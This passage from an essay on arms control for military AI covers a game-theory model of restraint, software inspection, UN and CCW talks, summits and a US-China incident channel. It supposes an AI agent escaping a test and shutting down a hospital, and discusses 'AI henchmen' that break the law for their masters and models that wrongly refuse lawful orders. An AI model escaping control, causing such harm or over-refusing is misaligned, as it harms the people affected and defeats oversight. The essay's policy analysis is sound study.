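The Pentagon could settle much of this without revealing how any weapon works. It could publish how many weapons have gone through the senior review since 2012, how many failed and how many received a waiver. If 30 weapons had been submitted and officials had rejected or changed 10, the review would clearly be more than a formality. If nearly all had bypassed it through exceptions and waivers, the two approvals would offer little protection. The updated directive would show whether testing time has been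 shortened. The most useful evidence would come from inspectors running the same tests on a commercial model and its military version, including orders to stop and crises with a deadline, and publishing both failure rates.

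## Could states agree on limits that reduce the demand?

A government that tests its military AI strictly, or refuses to build some kinds, may worry that a rival will do neither. People who want democracies to arm first conclude that restraint by one side is wasted. Whether they are right depends on how likely the rival is to show restraint too, and how soon anyone would notice if it did not.

### What a state gains by holding back

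Suppose two states each decide whether to build a new autonomous weapon without knowing the other's decision. The table gives one state's results on an invented scale. The other state faces the same choice.

| | The rival holds back | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| The state builds | 8 | 4 |

Both states do best if neither builds the weapon, because they save money and avoid accidents. Each does worst if only its rival builds it. If a state values these outcomes at 10 and 0, building alone at 8, and both building at 4, then a 50 per cent chance that its rival will hold back gives it an expected value of 5 from holding back and 6 from building. It therefore builds, although it would prefer that neither did. It would hold back only if it were at least 67 per cent confident that its rival would too.

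Now suppose inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of catching a breach early enough for the other side to build the weapon too, which leaves both states with 4. For the same half-trusting state, holding back is now worth 6, because if the rival cheats, the state still gets 4 half the time instead of always getting nothing. Building is worth only 5, because inspectors may expose the state's secret lead in time for the rival to catch up. The state therefore holds back, although it trusts the rival no more than before.

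Some governments would value a lead more than mutual restraint. If being the only state with the weapon scores 12 instead of 8, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say supporters of racing see it. The next table shows how confident a state must be in its rival before restraint is the better choice.

| Chance of detecting a breach | Lead worth 8 | Lead worth 12 |
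|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | Never enough |
| 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 75% | 17% | 20% |
| 90% | 7% | 7% |

If *d* is the chance of detection, the required confidence is ⅔(1 − *d*) in the first case and (2 − 2*d*)/(1 + 2*d*) in the second. So restraint is indeed pointless if the rival is certain to build, or if the weapon is tempting and nobody can detect it. Otherwise, good inspection can replace most of the trust.

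Inspectors can also accuse an innocent state, which could end the agreement. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that they falsely accuse either of two honest states, the chance of at least one false accusation within ten years is about 65 per cent.

The scores also depend on the weapon. A state might be worse off as the only owner of a weapon it cannot stop than it would be without one. Two governments that both believe this hardly need inspectors. Limits are harder to agree on for a weapon that works well and stays under its owner's command, because each side would want to have it.

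### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each sent inspectors to check that the other complied. Satellites can photograph a missile factory, and a missile cut in half stays destroyed. Inspectors have much less to look at when a treaty limits software. An inspector could confirm that a swarm's drones attack only when their software calculates at least a 95 per cent chance that the target is a tank, and the next day the army could load the indiscriminate version.

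Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that some armed drones may switch between attacking with a person's approval and attacking by themselves, depending on the mission. A drone that complies with a limit on one mission could therefore break it on another. Even with the whole model, inspectors could not reliably tell from its weights how it chooses targets. But they might learn how to fool it, which gives the owner a good reason to refuse them access.

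Some checks would still work. Inspectors could calculate a short digital fingerprint of the software, without reading the file, and later check whether the drones still carried the same version. A match wouldn't show what the software does, and an army could reinstall the approved version before each visit. Counting drones or large data centres is easier. Inspectors could also check that each drone has a radio receiver and watch a recall test. But a receiver is no use if the software ignores its signals in battle, so the features that are easiest to inspect give only partial protection.

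The Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no provision for routine inspections. A ban on certain military software without inspections would leave states about as uncertain whether others were complying.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that limits weapons thought to be excessively cruel or indiscriminate. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army depended on them. The convention now has 128 parties, and any one of them can block a decision.

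The expert group that prepared a possible agreement made some progress. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This would include the tank-hunting swarm, but not a program that breaks into power grids or one that only advises officers. According to a United Nations transcript, the group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. The Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine reports in *Росія не зняла заперечень* that the American and Russian delegations had removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

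The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, has voted on the subject every year since 2023:

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | What the resolution asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report by the Secretary-General |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Informal consultations in New York |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Completion of the Geneva draft, with a view to future negotiations |
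| October 2026 (committee) | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations |

Support for the UN's nonbinding resolutions hardly changed after 2024, even though their requests became more demanding, but the American position did change. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports that the United States vigorously opposed a mandate for treaty negotiations in 2024, but the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* shows that it was not among the three states that voted against that year's resolution. In 2025 and 2026 it voted no, along with Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.

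The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia immediately blocked the agenda because it opposed observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, taking part in the debate (The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*). Early on 21 November the parties agreed to spend two years trying to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty, writes that Russia had rejected the word "negotiate" (Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

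The experts may recommend making the instrument a binding protocol, so the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, could fairly say that a treaty was still possible (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). But any state that opposes a treaty can block it again in 2028, and armies ordering weapons today face no new limit.

### Who wants what

*Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch negotiations on binding rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Under the Red Cross proposal, a swarm that attacks any warm body would be illegal, but one that attacks only tanks could remain legal within limits.

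The United States would largely leave controls to each state, in line with existing humanitarian law. At the experts' meeting in March 2026, its delegates rejected fixed thresholds for human control because these could constrain military operations (Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*). Their objection is reasonable for the automatic guns that protect ships from missiles, but a treaty could exempt these.

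Russia was the most obstructive. Diplomats told The Guardian that its delegation deliberately delayed the discussions, while the Americans looked for a statement everyone could accept. Campaigners suspect that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

China abstained in 2025 and 2026. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, calls its position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". According to RBC-Ukraine, China was open to a new protocol in November. But in a 2022 working paper, it proposed banning only "unacceptable" weapons, which would have to be lethal, operate without any human involvement, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. An unstoppable swarm that attacked only tanks and never learned would be legal under this proposal. Simmons-Edler and colleagues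 object that thresholds like the one on learning exclude most weapons that armies already use. They also report that critics consider the American definition so broad that it might cover naval mines.

Reports conflict on where France and Germany stand. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists them among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate in October, but RBC-Ukraine lists them among those that preferred a non-binding agreement in November. Both outlets were relaying reporting by The Guardian.

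The states that want a treaty could write one outside the CCW, as others did for landmines in 1997. A treaty without the United States, Russia and China would leave the largest military customers free to buy what they liked. States may also leave a treaty if they fear being the only side it restrains. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, withdrew from the landmine ban in 2025 and 2026 because Russia had never joined it and had invaded Ukraine.

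### Summits and a hotline

Governments have also tried voluntary principles. In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the first summit's call to action in The Hague. In Seoul in 2024, 61 states endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, signed its declaration. The United States and China did not. Russia endorsed none of the three documents.

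The clearest agreement between the two leading AI powers is very narrow. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement included no inspections. The restraint game suggests it could do without them because neither government had much to gain from handing this decision to a machine. Even so, the next American administration rejected a broader version. In December 2025, the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain and France among the nine.

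In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They could not agree on a name for the talks, which the White House called a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government called an "AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026, from the Russian state outlet Sputnik).

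The channel could stop an accident from becoming a war. If a commercial AI agent escaped from a test and shut down a Chinese hospital, American officials could warn Beijing before it mistook the accident for an attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. The channel would do little to detect a secret weapons programme, because it relies on governments to report their own activities. A government could also use it to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident.

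Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit's limited results may be close to the most that current relations allow. China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so neither side wants to slow down.

### Making malevolent AI a crime

A state can adopt some limits without waiting for its rivals. Yampolskiy wanted building malevolent AI to be a crime. The United States set a precedent in 1990, when it made developing a biological weapon a crime punishable by up to life in prison.

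Such a law could deter cults, criminals and rogue employees. It would deter a defence ministry much less, because the government that orders the system also employs the prosecutors and can exempt itself. It might still help an engineer refuse an assignment, since he could cite a statute instead of his conscience.

Legislators could avoid defining "malevolent" by prohibiting something narrower, such as knowingly fielding an autonomous weapon that neither stops on command nor switches itself off after a set time. A court could more easily examine a test of whether a weapon stops than judge whether an AI was malevolent. This offence would cover a swarm that cannot be stopped, but not an obedient swarm that a ruler turned on protesters.

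### Models that refuse unlawful orders

The second proposal deals with the obedient swarm. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should be loyal to their users only within the law. Developers would train them to refuse illegal actions, including breaches of core constitutional and criminal law. The paper contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law when their masters want them to. Older proposals required programmers to translate each legal rule into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues think this is now unnecessary because current models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts.

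An army could adopt such models without giving up any lawful attack, so it would lose little if a rival did not adopt them. The models would also protect a president from his own generals. The proposal appears compatible with "any lawful use", though the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate" might let a defence secretary exclude a developer that trained its model this way.

Commanders would object to a model that refuses unlawful orders because it would also refuse some lawful ones. Suppose it judges the lawfulness of orders correctly 99 per cent of the time, and 10 orders in 10,000 are unlawful. It would refuse about 10 unlawful orders and 100 lawful ones, so about ten in every eleven refusals would be mistakes. Officers might soon ask for a version that refused less. The model could instead pass doubtful orders to a military lawyer, but there would be time for that only before a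 planned strike, not when a missile is incoming. Officers could still lie to the model about the target.

The more serious objection is that a state can write the law it wants. If a ruler controls parliament, it could make a protest illegal and authorise drones to break it up, and a law-following model would then help. O'Keefe's proposal is more useful earlier, when a would-be dictator still has to break the law to gain power over parliament and the courts. He would have to either change the law openly, which gives opponents time to organise, or find people willing to carry out the illegal orders.

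A ruler could also change what the models count as law. A model that followed only the laws in force during its training would refuse orders that parliament had since made lawful, so somebody has to update it. If the defence ministry does this alone, a ruler who controls the ministry can add a forged decree to the update. Requiring a court to approve each update would make this harder, if the judges were still independent.
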